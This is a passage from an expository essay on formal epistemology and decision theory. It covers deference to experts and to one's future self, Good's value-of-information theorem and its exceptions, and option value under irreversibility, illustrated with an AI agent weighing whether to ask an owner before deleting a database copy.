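The expert with credences of 0.2 and 0.8 fails this test, because you expect to lose 1 by letting it bet and to break even by betting on either world yourself. The expert with credences of 0.7 and 0.4 can pass, but only if your own credence in a is between 0.4 and 0.7. If yours is 0.5, you should be glad to let that expert place an even bet, since it will pick the right world. If yours is 0.9, you should not always let it decide. A bet that wins 1 in world a and loses 3 in world b has an expected value of 0.6 for you, but the expert would turn it down in either world.

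Value does not require the martingale property. In another of their examples, your credence in a is 0.5, while the expert's is 0.9 in world a and 0.2 in world b. The expert's possible credences average 0.55, not 0.5, but the expert is closer to the truth than you are in both worlds, so you should let it decide. If you are certain that the expert is not modest, Value is equivalent to Reflection and the martingale property holds. Otherwise, an agent can expect its credence to rise and still be right to leave a decision to its later self.

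If, and only if, an agent does not value its future credences, a bookmaker can choose two fixed menus of bets, one for today and one for later, that together guarantee it a loss. This explains why fixed bets cannot exploit Zollman and Dorst's coin-watcher who does not know her own credences.

### Total trust

Checking every possible decision would be a hopeless way to find out whether to defer. Dorst and colleagues therefore look for a direct relation between your opinions and the expert's, which they call Total Trust. Let X be any quantity, such as the cost of rebuilding a lost database, and let E_P(X) be the expert's estimate of it. For every X and every threshold t:

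E0(X | E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Supposing that the expert's estimate is at least t, your estimate should be at least t too. The same holds for "at most".

The inequality allows for modesty. In *Evidence*, Dorst imagines that you and Imani are the only candidates for being the expert. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while your credence is 0.5 for each of you. If you learn that the expert's credence that Imani is the expert is exactly 0.5, you can infer that the expert is you, not Imani. The expert lacked this information when it formed that credence, and the information counts against the claim that Imani is the expert. Learning that the expert's credence is at least 0.5 excludes only lower credences, which can only favour the claim, since the expert's credences tend to be higher when a claim is true.

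An earlier version of the principle applied only to credences in propositions, including conditional ones. Dorst had conjectured that it was equivalent to Value, but Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample by computer. You have credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 in three worlds, and the expert's credences depend on which world is actual. You trust the expert about every proposition, as the earlier principle requires. A bet wins 29 in the first world, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The expert would accept it in every world, since its expected value by the expert's credences is 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6. Its expected value by your credences is −0.26, so you would rather decide for yourself. Total Trust rules this case out because it also covers estimates of the bet's value.

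Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust and Value are equivalent, at least when there are finitely many worlds. If Total Trust fails, then for some X and t, you expect X to be less than t when the expert's estimate of X is at least t. Suppose the expert can choose between X and a fixed sum just below t, set so that the expert takes X exactly when its estimate is at least t. In those cases you expect X to be worth less than the sum, so you would rather take the sum yourself, and Value fails.

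To prove the converse, suppose you would rather choose some option yourself than let the expert choose. You then expect the expert's choice to fall short of that option. If Total Trust held, the expert would also have to expect a shortfall in at least one world, which is possible because a modest expert is unsure what it will choose. Some combination of an option and an opinion the expert might have gives the largest expected shortfall. An expert with that opinion expects its favourite option to do at least as well as any other, so (leaving ties aside) the option in that combination must be the one it will choose. You therefore know that whenever the expert's estimate of this shortfall is that high, the true shortfall is zero, which contradicts Total Trust.

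Another theorem describes when you can totally trust an expert. Each set of opinions the expert might have must be an average of the opinions it would have after learning that this set was its own and the other sets it thinks it might have. Your own opinions must also be an average of the expert's possible opinions. In the first example, 0.7 is halfway between 1, the credence the expert would have after learning this, and 0.4, the other possibility. For the source that is always wrong, 0.2 does not lie between 1 and 0.8, so nobody who thinks both worlds possible can totally trust it.

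### Trust and expected accuracy

Dorst and colleagues also prove that you totally trust an expert's estimate of a quantity if and only if you expect it to be at least as accurate as your own by every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable here if you always expect your own estimate to do better by it than any other particular number. Squared error is the most familiar example.

Value leads to expected accuracy because choosing an estimate is itself a decision, and if the payoff depends on accuracy, the expert will choose its own estimate. The converse depends on our being able to choose the measure of accuracy. If trust fails over some range of thresholds, we can construct a measure that gives most of its weight to errors in that range, and you will expect your own estimate to be better by that measure.

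Expecting an expert to be more accurate than you on one measure is not enough for you to totally trust it. Suppose your credences in three worlds are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. In the third world, the expert agrees with you. In the other two, it has ruled out the third world and has a credence of 0.9 in the first. You expect the expert to have a lower squared error than you about every proposition. But given that its credence in the first world is 0.9, yours is only 0.8, so you consider the expert overconfident and do not totally trust it. Similarly, a developer who finds that a new model has a lower average squared error than the old one has not shown that the new model would make every decision better.

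### Trust on some questions only

So far, trusting an expert has meant trusting it about everything. In practice, people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but ignore her views on cooking. We can restrict Total Trust to quantities that depend only on the answer to a given question, and restrict Value to decisions whose payoffs depend only on that answer. Trust and Reflection then differ even if the expert is not modest at all.

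The LessWrong post *local trust* describes Alice, a forecaster whose credence in rain is always 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1. Your credence in rain is 0.4. If you learn that Alice's is at least 0.75, yours rises to 0.75. If you learn that hers is exactly 0.75, yours rises only to 0.70. These figures are consistent if, for example, one in six of her forecasts of at least 0.75 is 1 and those are always right. You violate Reflection because you don't adopt her credence of 0.75 when you learn it, although she may know her own credences perfectly. You would still rather let her place any bet on rain than place it yourself before hearing her forecast. Hearing the forecast first and then acting on your own corrected credence would be better still.

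The same distinction applies to the agent deciding whether to delete a database copy. Suppose it knows that it will underreact to the owner's answer. If the owner answers "needed", its credence that someone needs the copy will be 0.20, although the evidence will support 0.32. If the owner answers "not needed", its credence will be 0.03, although the evidence will support 0.006. Both cases violate Reflection. But if the agent supposes that its later credence will be at least 0.20, its present credence is 0.32, which is higher. If it supposes that its later credence will be at most 0.03, its present credence is 0.006, which is lower. The agent can therefore trust its later self on this question.

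When the choice is between two options, trust is enough to ensure that leaving the choice open is no worse than making it now. The later self will delete the copy if its credence is below 1/11 and otherwise keep it. Because the agent trusts its later self, it already agrees with what that self would do, both on the supposition that the later credence is below 1/11 and on the supposition that it isn't. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that trusting an expert on a question is always equivalent to valuing the expert's decisions on that question, but they prove only that valuing the decisions implies trust.

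Overconfidence is more dangerous. If the agent will be certain of whatever the owner says, trust fails, because its present credence that the copy is needed, given that its later credence will be 0, is 0.006. With the original utilities this does no harm, since the agent will still delete after "not needed" and keep after "needed". But if losing a needed copy had a utility of −2,000, the agent should keep the copy whatever the owner says, because even a credence of 0.006 is above the new threshold of about 0.005. Its overconfident later self would still delete the copy after "not needed", so leaving the decision to that self has an expected utility of 0.855 × 10 − 0.005 × 2,000 = −1.45, compared with 0 for keeping the copy.

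The overconfident future self also has a higher expected squared error than the present self (0.10 against 0.0475), but with the original utilities, the agent should still leave the decision to the future self. Someone who is less accurate on average can therefore be the right one to make a particular decision, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold their credence falls.

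### A later self that has lost information

A future self may lack information that the agent has now. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes deferring to people's information from deferring to their judgment, meaning how they respond to the information they have. If a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain but you have secretly been seeding the clouds, you should not adopt her 5%, even if you trust her judgment completely. Your credence should be what hers would be if she knew about the seeding.

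Elga calls an advisor whom you treat in this way a guru. If X is the extra information that you have now and will lack later, supposing that your later credences will be ρ, the rule for your future self is:

Cr0(A | Cr1 = ρ) = ρ(A | X)

This gives the right answer in cases like the forgotten spaghetti dinner, because your later credence would be high conditional on what you remember now. Other philosophers had made an exception to Reflection for forgetting. Elga objects that even a forgetful future self's opinions should constrain your present ones.

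The database agent shows why. Suppose it has read the finance team's message and has a credence of 0.99 that someone needs the copy. Overnight it will lose the message but get the owner's answer. If the owner answers "not needed", its credence tomorrow will be 0.006. Under Elga's rule, the agent's credence now, supposing that its later credence will be 0.006, should equal what that later credence would be given the message. If the message and the owner's answer are independent evidence, this is about 0.92. It is lower than 0.99 because the owner's answer is still evidence that nobody needs the copy.

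But for an agent that has to plan, Elga's rule has the same gap as New Reflection. It concerns what the later self would think if it had the information, but the later self will act on what it actually thinks. With a credence of 0.006, it will delete the copy. So the agent may have good reason to make the decision today, even if it treats its future self as a guru.

Losing track of time causes a different problem. Elga imagines waiting without a watch for a train that has a 50% chance of coming and, if it comes, will arrive in exactly one hour. After 55 minutes you will be unsure whether the hour is up, so your credence that the train will come will have fallen to, say, 0.40. You know this at the start, but you should not lower your credence in advance. You should defer instead to the credence you will have after 55 minutes on the supposition that exactly 55 minutes have passed. An agent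 without a reliable clock could similarly mistake a short silence for a long one while waiting for someone to object to a deletion.

Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable even with these corrections. If a trusted forecaster becomes confident that it will rain eggplants, you should conclude that the forecaster has gone wrong, and the same applies to your future self. An agent should therefore limit which future opinions it will adopt. It also needs to allow for the chance that it is a poor judge of advisors.

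Formal arguments for Reflection usually assume that people have perfect access to their own beliefs. The philosopher Aaron Bronfman argues that this assumption seems irrelevant to the intuitive case for the principle, which is that someone who expects to reason well and gain information should defer to their later self. He replaces it with an assumption of self-trust, which is formally weaker and fits the intuitive argument better. Self-trust also suits artificial agents, since an agent may have grounds for relying on its later judgment without being able to determine its exact credences.

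### A later self that has only thought for longer

Total Trust does not cover an agent that spends the night tracing connections through configuration files, because the models behind it assume that everyone's credences obey the probability laws and that nobody is uncertain about logic. Logical inductors, the reasoners whose probabilities no efficient trader can exploit without limit, are uncertain about logic, and *Logical Induction* includes a theorem about when they trust their later selves. Roughly, for a claim φ and a probability p:

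E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

The reasoner's current probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above p, is at least about p. This is close to Total Trust for a single claim, with "later" meaning after more computation. For example, a logical inductor may give a conjecture a low probability today, but conditional on its later giving the conjecture a probability above 0.95, its current probability is at least about 0.95.

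The actual theorem is slightly weaker, because a reasoner that can describe its own beliefs has to cope with paradoxes. Consider the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so a reasoner that supposes this should give the sentence a probability of 0. A rule with a sharp cut-off at 0.5 would instead require a probability of at least 0.5.

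*Logical Induction* avoids this by replacing the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. The supposition that the later probability is above p gets a weight of 0 when clearly false, 1 when clearly true and something in between when the later probability is very close to p. Garrabrant and colleagues say the reasoner has only "limited-precision access" to its later beliefs. If it supposes that its later probability for the paradoxical sentence will be exactly 0.5, it considers the sentence very unlikely, but if it supposes only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of about 0.5. The reasoner can therefore trust its later self in general and still expect to outperform it on a paradox.

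The band over which the weight changes can shrink towards zero as the reasoner goes on thinking. A second limit in the theorem matters more for a working agent. The "≳" means that any shortfall tends to zero over an endless sequence of claims, but the theorem sets no bound on the shortfall for a particular claim on a particular day. This is because the paper's definition of a logical inductor rules out only unlimited profit for traders. A trader that exploits mistakes on finitely many days can make only a finite profit, so a reasoner could have absurd probabilities for its first million days and still be a logical inductor.

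No program can compute in general how long to wait before relying on a logical inductor's probability for a claim. Suppose one could give, for any claim and any margin of error, a day after which the probability would stay within that margin of 1 if the claim were provable. We could then test any claim by searching for a proof while checking whether the probability was ever outside a margin after the day given for it. If the claim were provable, we would eventually find a proof. If it were unprovable, we would eventually find the probability outside a margin too late, because a logical inductor's probability for an unprovable claim never approaches 1. The test would therefore determine whether any given claim was provable, which logicians have shown no program can do.

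*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) states a condition that does not depend on a limit. It concerns procedures that estimate a mathematical quantity Y from a set of arguments. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is some part of it, an estimator G should satisfy:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

An estimator that has seen only some of the arguments should expect its estimate, on average, to stay the same after it sees the rest. This is the martingale property applied to arguments instead of observations. Agreement on average does not by itself justify trusting the later estimate. An agent that plans to rely on its later conclusions needs another reason to expect them to be good, such as a record of how often its longer analyses have proved correct.

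The agent also has to decide whether the files are worth a night's work. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* cannot help with that, because it does not select which claims to evaluate. The paper's open problems include how a reasoner could direct its effort towards the claims that matter for a decision.

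## When free information is worth having before a choice

An agent that trusts its later self still has to decide whether to learn more before it chooses. The simplest case is when the information is free, meaning that learning it changes only the agent's credences, and not its options or the utilities of their outcomes. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that in this case, an agent that maximizes expected utility can never expect to do worse by learning before it chooses.

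Suppose the agent will learn exactly one of several possible findings, and write EU(A | E) for the expected utility of option A by the credences the agent will have after conditionalizing on finding E. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, states the theorem in a form equivalent to this:

Σ Cr(E) × max EU(A | E) ≥ max EU(A)

The sum runs over the possible findings, and "max" means the highest expected utility among the options. The left side is the expected utility of learning first, and the right side is that of choosing now. Their difference is the value of the information.

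The proof starts with the option that looks best today. That option will still be available whatever the agent finds, so the best option after the finding must do at least as well by the agent's new credences. This is true of every finding, so it is also true on average. Averaged over the findings, today's best option has the same expected utility it has today, so choosing after the finding has at least as much expected utility as choosing now. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes the theorem as comparing the average of some maxima with the maximum of an average, which can never be greater. The two are equal only if the same option is best whatever the agent learns.

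Others reached this result before Good. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, finds it in a 1931 article by Janina Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had reached it in a note he never published. The statistician L. J. Savage gave a similar argument. In 1951, David Blackwell went further and linked the value of information to a statistical measure of how informative a source is (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025). Roughly, one source is at least as valuable as another in every decision if and only if the second is equivalent to a noisier copy of the first. For example, if an owner is right 90% of the time and a colleague is right 60% of the time, reversing 37.5% of the owner's answers at random produces answers as accurate as the colleague's.

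### What the owner's answer is worth

An agent that has to choose now should delete the database copy, for an expected utility of 4.5. Suppose instead that it can first ask an owner who is always right. There is a 0.95 chance that the owner will answer "not needed", in which case the agent will delete the copy and gain 10. Otherwise it will keep the copy and gain nothing. Asking first raises its expected utility to 9.5, so the answer is worth 5.

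If the owner is right only 90% of the time, the agent will still delete after "not needed" and keep after "needed". The "not needed" answer contributes 0.855 × 10 − 0.005 × 100 = 8.05 and the "needed" answer contributes 0, so hearing from the owner is worth 8.05 − 4.5 = 3.55.

All of that gain comes from the less likely answer. The agent does what it would have done without asking if the answer is "not needed", but if the answer is "needed", it avoids a deletion that would have contributed 0.095 × 10 − 0.045 × 100 = −3.55. Asking was the right decision even though the agent will probably hear "not needed" and may conclude afterwards that it need not have asked.

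| How often the owner is right | Credence after "needed" | Choice after "needed" | Expected utility of asking first | Worth of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.07 | delete | 4.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.14 | keep | 5.875 | 1.375 |
| 90% | 0.32 | keep | 8.05 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 1 | keep | 9.5 | 5 |

If the owner is right 60% of the time, a "needed" answer raises the agent's credence that the copy is needed, but only to 0.07. That is below the threshold of 1/11, so the agent will delete the copy whatever the owner says, and the answer is worth nothing here. The owner must be right more than about 65.5% of the time for the answer to change the agent's choice. Above that, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.145 to the answer's value.

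An answer that doesn't help with the decision may still improve the agent's beliefs. Pettigrew describes a parallel theorem by Graham Oddie that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of an agent's credences and often raises it. A curious agent might ask the 60% owner for that reason, but an agent that only wants to free disk space should not bother.

### Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes

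Good's proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a rival theory for agents that care more about how badly things could go than an expected utility maximizer does. An option's risk-weighted expected utility starts with the utility of its worst possible outcome. It then adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a probability of 0.9 counts for 0.81 of its size instead of 0.9, which makes the agent cautious.

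Such an agent can have reason to refuse the owner's answer. Suppose r(p) = p², losing a needed copy has a utility of −800, and the owner is right 90% of the time. The agent evaluates its options as follows.

- **Deleting now:** −800 + 0.95² × 810 ≈ −69. Keeping the copy is worth 0, so without an answer the agent will keep it.
- **Deleting after "not needed":** −800 + 0.994² × 810 ≈ 0.6. This is slightly better than keeping the copy, so the agent knows that it will delete if it gets this answer.
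- **Asking and then acting on the answer, as it looks today:** −800 + 0.995² × 800 + 0.855² × 10 ≈ −0.7. This is worse than keeping the copy without asking.

The agent would therefore rather not ask, even though an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities would value asking at 0.855 × 10 − 0.005 × 800 = 4.55. Before asking, the agent has a 0.855 chance of gaining 10, and squaring that probability reduces the value of the gain to 7.3. The small chance that a wrong answer will lead it to delete a needed copy counts as a loss of 8.0. Once the owner has said "not needed", the gain is almost certain and outweighs the risk. The agent could ask and then keep the copy regardless, but it can foresee that it would delete the copy after hearing that answer.

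Buchak's diagnosis, in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), is that the gains from good evidence sometimes fail to offset the risk of misleading evidence. Several philosophers object to her theory because it can favour avoiding free evidence, and Neth notes that Buchak herself considers this a serious drawback. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, argue instead that if her kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable from the standpoint of belief. The database case supports the objection, at least for an agent whose preferences ought to be stable. The agent would turn down a free answer only because it disagrees with the choice it would make after seeing it, even though it would make that choice with the same utilities and correctly updated credences.

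### Agents without exact credences

An agent with no good grounds for choosing a credence of 0.05 over one of 0.10 might decline to choose. Philosophers represent its imprecise credence by a set of probability functions, each an acceptable way of making its opinion exact. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld have shown that such agents may avoid free information. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not hold for these agents under the plausible decision rules.

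Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, uses a puzzle by Roger White to explain the problem. Jack has a fair coin and knows whether some claim A is true. You know nothing about A. Jack paints over both faces of the coin so that you cannot tell which is heads. He then writes whichever of "A" and "not A" is true on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. You can bet on heads, winning $100 if right and losing $90 if wrong. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 1/2, so the bet is worth $5.

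Suppose you watch the toss before deciding, and the coin lands with "A" facing up. Then it has landed heads if and only if A is true. Since your credence in A covers everything between 0 and 1, your credence in heads now does too. The same happens if you see "not A", so either way, watching the toss makes your exact credence in heads completely vague.

What you do next depends on your decision rule. Under a popular rule called maximality, an option is acceptable unless another has a higher expected utility by every function in the set. Once you have watched the toss, both taking the bet and declining it are acceptable, so you may turn down a bet you now value at $5. You may therefore pay a small sum to avoid watching. But Bradley and Steele show that, on one way of extending maximality to a series of choices, accepting free evidence is always acceptable too.

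Imprecision does not always cause this trouble. If the database agent's credence that someone needs the copy ranges from 0.05 to 0.10, it has no definite preference today between deleting and keeping. But if it asks an owner who is right 90% of the time, "not needed" will lower the whole range to about 0.01 or less, and "needed" will raise it to at least 0.32. Whichever answer the agent gets, every function in the set will then give the same best action. The answer is also worth at least 3.55 according to every function, so asking is a good way to escape the imprecision in this case.

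Molinari replies to the coin puzzle by separating two ways of valuing evidence, never paying to avoid it and deferring to one's informed self. Imprecise agents sometimes fail to do the first. A gamble is desirable to an agent if it has positive expected utility by every function in the agent's set. On Molinari's principle, an agent defers to its informed self if, supposing that the informed self would find a gamble desirable, the agent does too. When all the credences are exact, this reduces to Total Trust. Molinari proves that imprecise agents who rule out no possibilities in advance always defer in this way to the self that has conditionalized on the true finding.

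The coin puzzle is no exception. After the toss, you will not find either side of the bet desirable, so you will have no definite preference to defer to now. A stricter principle would require your present range of credences to match the range you expect to have later, so you would have to give up your credence of 1/2 in heads even though you know the coin is fair.

This answers the charge that imprecise agents distrust their evidence, but it does not guarantee that they will choose well when their later opinions are too vague to decide between the options. Another of Molinari's results suggests a remedy for choices between two options. An agent can adopt a policy of taking one option unless its informed self definitely prefers the other. It should be at least as happy with this policy as with simply taking the first option. If you decide today to take the bet unless you later definitely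 prefer not to, you can watch the toss without giving up the $5.

### Doubt about one's own updating

The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalize, not just that it will, because the decision to look depends on what the agent expects to do with what it finds. Neth argues that a rational agent should not be certain of this, since how its credences will change is an empirical matter. A stroke could damage a person's reasoning, and an artificial agent can malfunction. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so artificial agents will at best approximate it.

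In one of Neth's examples, Ann is offered bets on the second of two tosses of a coin that may be biased either way. She can make a small bet on heads or tails, which wins or loses $1, or a large one, which wins $2 or loses $10. She can also decline to bet. With no evidence about the bias, she expects to make nothing.

If she sees the first toss, she should raise her credence that the second will land the same way to 2/3. A small bet is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = $1/3, while a large one is worth 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 10 = −$2. But Ann thinks there is a probability ε that she will overreact and take the large bet. (Neth has her credence jump to 0.9, at which the two bets tie, so the jump has to be slightly bigger for the example to work.) Her expected gain from seeing the first toss is:

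(1 − ε) × 1/3 − ε × 2

This is negative if ε is greater than 1/7. Ann should then refuse to look, even if she would in fact have responded perfectly.

Neth assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which option is actually best, and proves that even the slightest doubt of this kind makes free information worth refusing in some possible decision. On this assumption, such doubt can never make information more valuable. Neth uses these results to explain why teachers hide students' names when they grade and why people avoid advertising designed to influence them. In both cases, people may give the information too much weight even if it is accurate.

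A failure in some possible decision may not matter in the decision at hand. The worst the database agent could do with the owner's answer is reverse it, deleting after "needed" and keeping after "not needed", which has an expected utility of −3.55. If the agent has a probability ε of doing this and otherwise responds correctly, asking has an expected utility of 8.05 − 11.6ε. Deleting now has an expected utility of 4.5, so asking is better unless ε is above about 0.31, and the agent would need serious doubts about its own reasoning to have a reason not to ask.

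The doubt matters more when the agent would choose a safe option without the information and a mistake could lead it to choose a dangerous one. The overconfident agent that stood to lose 2,000 by deleting a needed copy was in this position.

Good pointed out in 1974 that his argument does not apply when you are deciding whether someone else should learn more before making a decision, because they may respond to the evidence in ways you would not endorse. An agent that doubts its own updating faces much the same problem with its future self.

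### Evidence that does not form a partition

In Good's setting, the possible findings form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true and the agent can tell which one it has learned. The owner's two answers form a partition, but Das (2023) argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that what we learn from our senses often does not.

Das imagines that you are about to look at and smell a wall. You are 99% confident that it is red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance that it is white sandalwood under a red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is ordinary red wood with sandalwood perfume on it. In all three cases, it will look red and smell of sandalwood. Das assumes that perception, when it works, gives you evidence about the wall itself and not just about how it looks and smells. If the wall is as you expect, you learn that it is red and made of sandalwood, and your credence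 in this should rise to 1. If it is white, you still learn by smell that it is sandalwood. This rules out only the perfumed wood, so your credence should rise to about 0.995 (0.99/0.995). If it is perfumed, you still learn by sight that it is red. This rules out only the white wall, so your credence should rise to the same value.

Your evidence is true in every case and you conditionalize on it correctly, yet your credence is certain to rise. This violates the martingale property, and it affects what you should do. Suppose you must choose between a sure payment of 0.9925 and a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood. Before examining the wall, you should take the sure payment, because you value the bet at 0.99. After examining it, you will take the bet whatever you learn. By your present credences, this switch lowers your expected payoff by 0.0025, so you should decide before you enter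 the room.

The failure depends on a particular combination of findings. If the only possible deception were the red light, your evidence would still not form a partition, because when the wall was white you could not tell that you were not seeing a red one. But you would become certain that the wall was red only when it was, and otherwise your credence would not change. Looking could not mislead you, so free information would keep its value. With two possible deceptions, in each bad case you can rule out the other, so your credence rises even when you have been deceived.

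Someone who thinks you learn only how the wall looks and smells will reject the example, because on that view you learn the same thing in all three cases and your credence stays at 0.99. A software agent can often adopt this view as a precaution. Suppose it reads a log entry reporting that a backup has finished. If it conditionalizes on the log containing this entry, it can still allow for a faulty log. But if it treats the backup itself as observed, it may become more confident in exactly the cases where the log is wrong.

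### When learning changes the situation

Sometimes learning affects the options themselves. Schwarz adapts an example from Bradley and Steele in which you prefer a crime novel to a biography because you enjoy the suspense. Before choosing, you can read a summary that names the villain. If you read it, you will rationally choose the biography, but you would rather stay ignorant and enjoy the novel. Even if reading the summary takes no money or effort, it is not free in Good's sense, because it makes the novel less valuable to you.

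A question can also change what the person answering it wants. The database owner may not have thought about the old copy for years and, once asked, may decide to keep it just in case. Whether this change is a loss depends on the agent's purpose. If the agent is meant to serve the owner, the owner's considered decision is probably better guidance than their earlier indifference. But when the agent calculates the value of asking, it should account for the possibility that asking will change the answer.

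Other people may also respond to knowing that someone has learned something, even if they do not know what. If a seller sees a buyer have a mechanic inspect a used car and then make an offer, the seller can infer that the car is sound and raise the price. A buyer who expects this may do better to make an offer without an inspection or to have the car inspected in secret.

Schwarz gives an artificial case in which the information itself is irrelevant. You can take a black box or a white one, and before choosing, you can look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has already put $1 in the black box if she predicted that you would look, or $2 in the white box if she predicted that you would not. The other box is empty. You think the two predictions are equally likely.

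If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1. If you do look, you will become confident that she predicted that you would look, and you will take the black box. By your present credences, that box is worth only 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so you should not look. This assumes causal decision theory, on which you evaluate an act by what it would bring about, and looking now cannot change what is in the boxes. The weather is irrelevant. By looking, you learn something about the predictor, and you now expect that acting on it will cost you money.

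### The cost of thinking

Very little information is free in practice. Neth mentions that nobody has to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner, or think for long before braking at a red light. An agent should gather information or think further only if doing so is worth more than the time, effort or money it takes.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out this idea around 1990 for programs that have to choose their own calculations. They treated each calculation as an action. Its value is how much it is expected to improve the program's eventual choice, minus the loss from the delay. A program should stop calculating and act when no further calculation has a positive value.

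The database agent's relevant calculation is to trace the connections through the configuration files. Suppose this would show for certain whether anyone needs the copy, but takes a night's work, which reduces utility by 2. If the agent only traces the files, its expected utility is 9.5 − 2 = 7.5. This is better than deleting the copy at once but worse than asking the owner, which has an expected utility of 8.05 if asking is free.

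The agent can do better still by asking the owner first and spending the night tracing the files only if the answer is "needed". After "not needed", its credence that someone needs the copy is only 0.0058, so tracing would add 0.0058 × 100, or about 0.6, to expected utility, which is less than the utility lost by spending the night on it. After "needed", the agent would keep the copy unless it traced the files. Tracing would have a 0.68 chance of showing that the copy can be deleted after all, which adds about 6.8. The whole plan has an expected utility of about 8.7.

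Planning ahead like this soon takes a lot of computation, since the number of possible sequences grows quickly. Russell and Wefald therefore proposed a simplification in which the program evaluates each calculation as if it would act immediately afterwards. This can miss information that is useful only in combination. Suppose the agent can ask two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time and whose mistakes are independent. Either answer alone is worth nothing, as the table shows. But if both colleagues say "needed", the agent's credence rises to about 0.106, which is above 1/11, so it should keep the copy. The two answers together are worth 0.28, but an agent that evaluated one question at a time would ask neither colleague.

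Working out what a calculation is worth requires another calculation, which also takes time. The agent cannot simply apply Good's formula to its own thinking, because the formula, like conditionalization, assumes the agent has no uncertainty about logic. In practice, a program has to estimate the benefit of further thought from experience, such as how often similar calculations have changed its choice and how much better the new choices were.

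## Waiting, hedging and acting when a choice cannot be undone

If the agent keeps the database copy for another day, it can still delete it after hearing the owner's answer, but once it has deleted the copy, the answer is useless to it. Deletion is irreversible, meaning that nobody can later undo its effects without excessive effort or expense. An agent that expects to learn more therefore has a reason to put off deleting.

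In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) used this idea to correct cost–benefit analysis. They considered whether to preserve or develop natural land when nobody yet knows how much either choice will be worth later. Analysts often replaced the uncertain future benefits with their averages, which makes development look too good if better information will arrive later. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

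Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short proof, and admits to having used averages too. A planner can preserve or develop the land in each of two periods, but development in the first period is permanent. B1 and B2 are the benefits in the two periods, and θ is what the planner will find out between them. The planner's choices in the first period have these values:

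Develop now: B1(develop) + E[B2(develop, θ)]

Preserve now, using averages: B1(preserve) + max{E[B2(preserve, θ)], E[B2(develop, θ)]}

Preserve now, expecting to learn: B1(preserve) + E[max{B2(preserve, θ), B2(develop, θ)}]

Preserving is worth at least as much to a planner who expects to learn as it is on averages, for the same reason as in Good's theorem. Developing has the same value on both methods, because a planner who has already developed the land has no choice left for the information to guide. Using averages therefore undervalues preservation and nothing else. The size of the error is the quasi-option value (QOV):

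QOV = E[max{B2(preserve, θ), B2(develop, θ)}] − max{E[B2(preserve, θ)], E[B2(develop, θ)]}

The quasi-option value does not depend on the planner disliking risk, but it is zero if the planner will know no more in the second period than in the first, even if the development is permanent. An impact penalty, which discourages an agent from changing its surroundings, would still count against developing in that case.

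In the database example, an agent that used averages would assume that it will still have today's credence of 0.05 when it chooses tomorrow. It would value keeping the copy for now at 4.5, the value of deleting it tomorrow instead of today, and would see no point in waiting. If the owner is right 90% of the time, keeping the copy until the owner answers is worth 8.05. The quasi-option value is the difference, 3.55.

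### Comparing the option with the action

Suppose another job cannot start until the agent decides what to do with the copy. Waiting a day for the answer then reduces utility by some amount c, whatever the agent decides afterwards. An agent that waits does not give up the 4.5 that deletion is worth, since it can still delete the copy tomorrow, so it should not delete the copy today just because 4.5 is more than the quasi-option value of 3.55.

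Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, therefore adds a "simple option value" (SOV), which is what the chance to act later would be worth without any new information. If NPV is the expected gain from acting now instead of never, the agent should act now only if:

NPV > QOV + SOV

For the database, the condition is 4.5 > 3.55 + (4.5 − c), so the agent should delete at once only if c, the loss from delay, is more than 3.55.

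One of Traeger's examples shows how much the extra term can matter. A project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Investing now has an expected gain of 1. An investor who waits learns the return and invests only if it is 4. If b is the value today of one unit received next period, waiting is worth 0.5 × 3b = 1.5b, so it is better than investing now whenever b is above 2/3. The quasi-option value is only 0.5b, so an investor who compared it with the expected gain of 1 from investing now would never wait.

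The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised a different measure, from finance, in a 1994 book. They define option value as the value of being able to act now or later, with learning, minus the value of being able to act only now or never. In the database case it is 3.55 − c, or zero if the loss from delay, c, exceeds 3.55. Traeger shows that the two measures generally differ, contrary to Fisher's argument that they are equivalent. Both still lead to the same decision when the agent uses each with its proper rule.

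### How good an investment has to be

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a firm that can build a factory for $800. The factory will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $1,100 − $800 = $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386.

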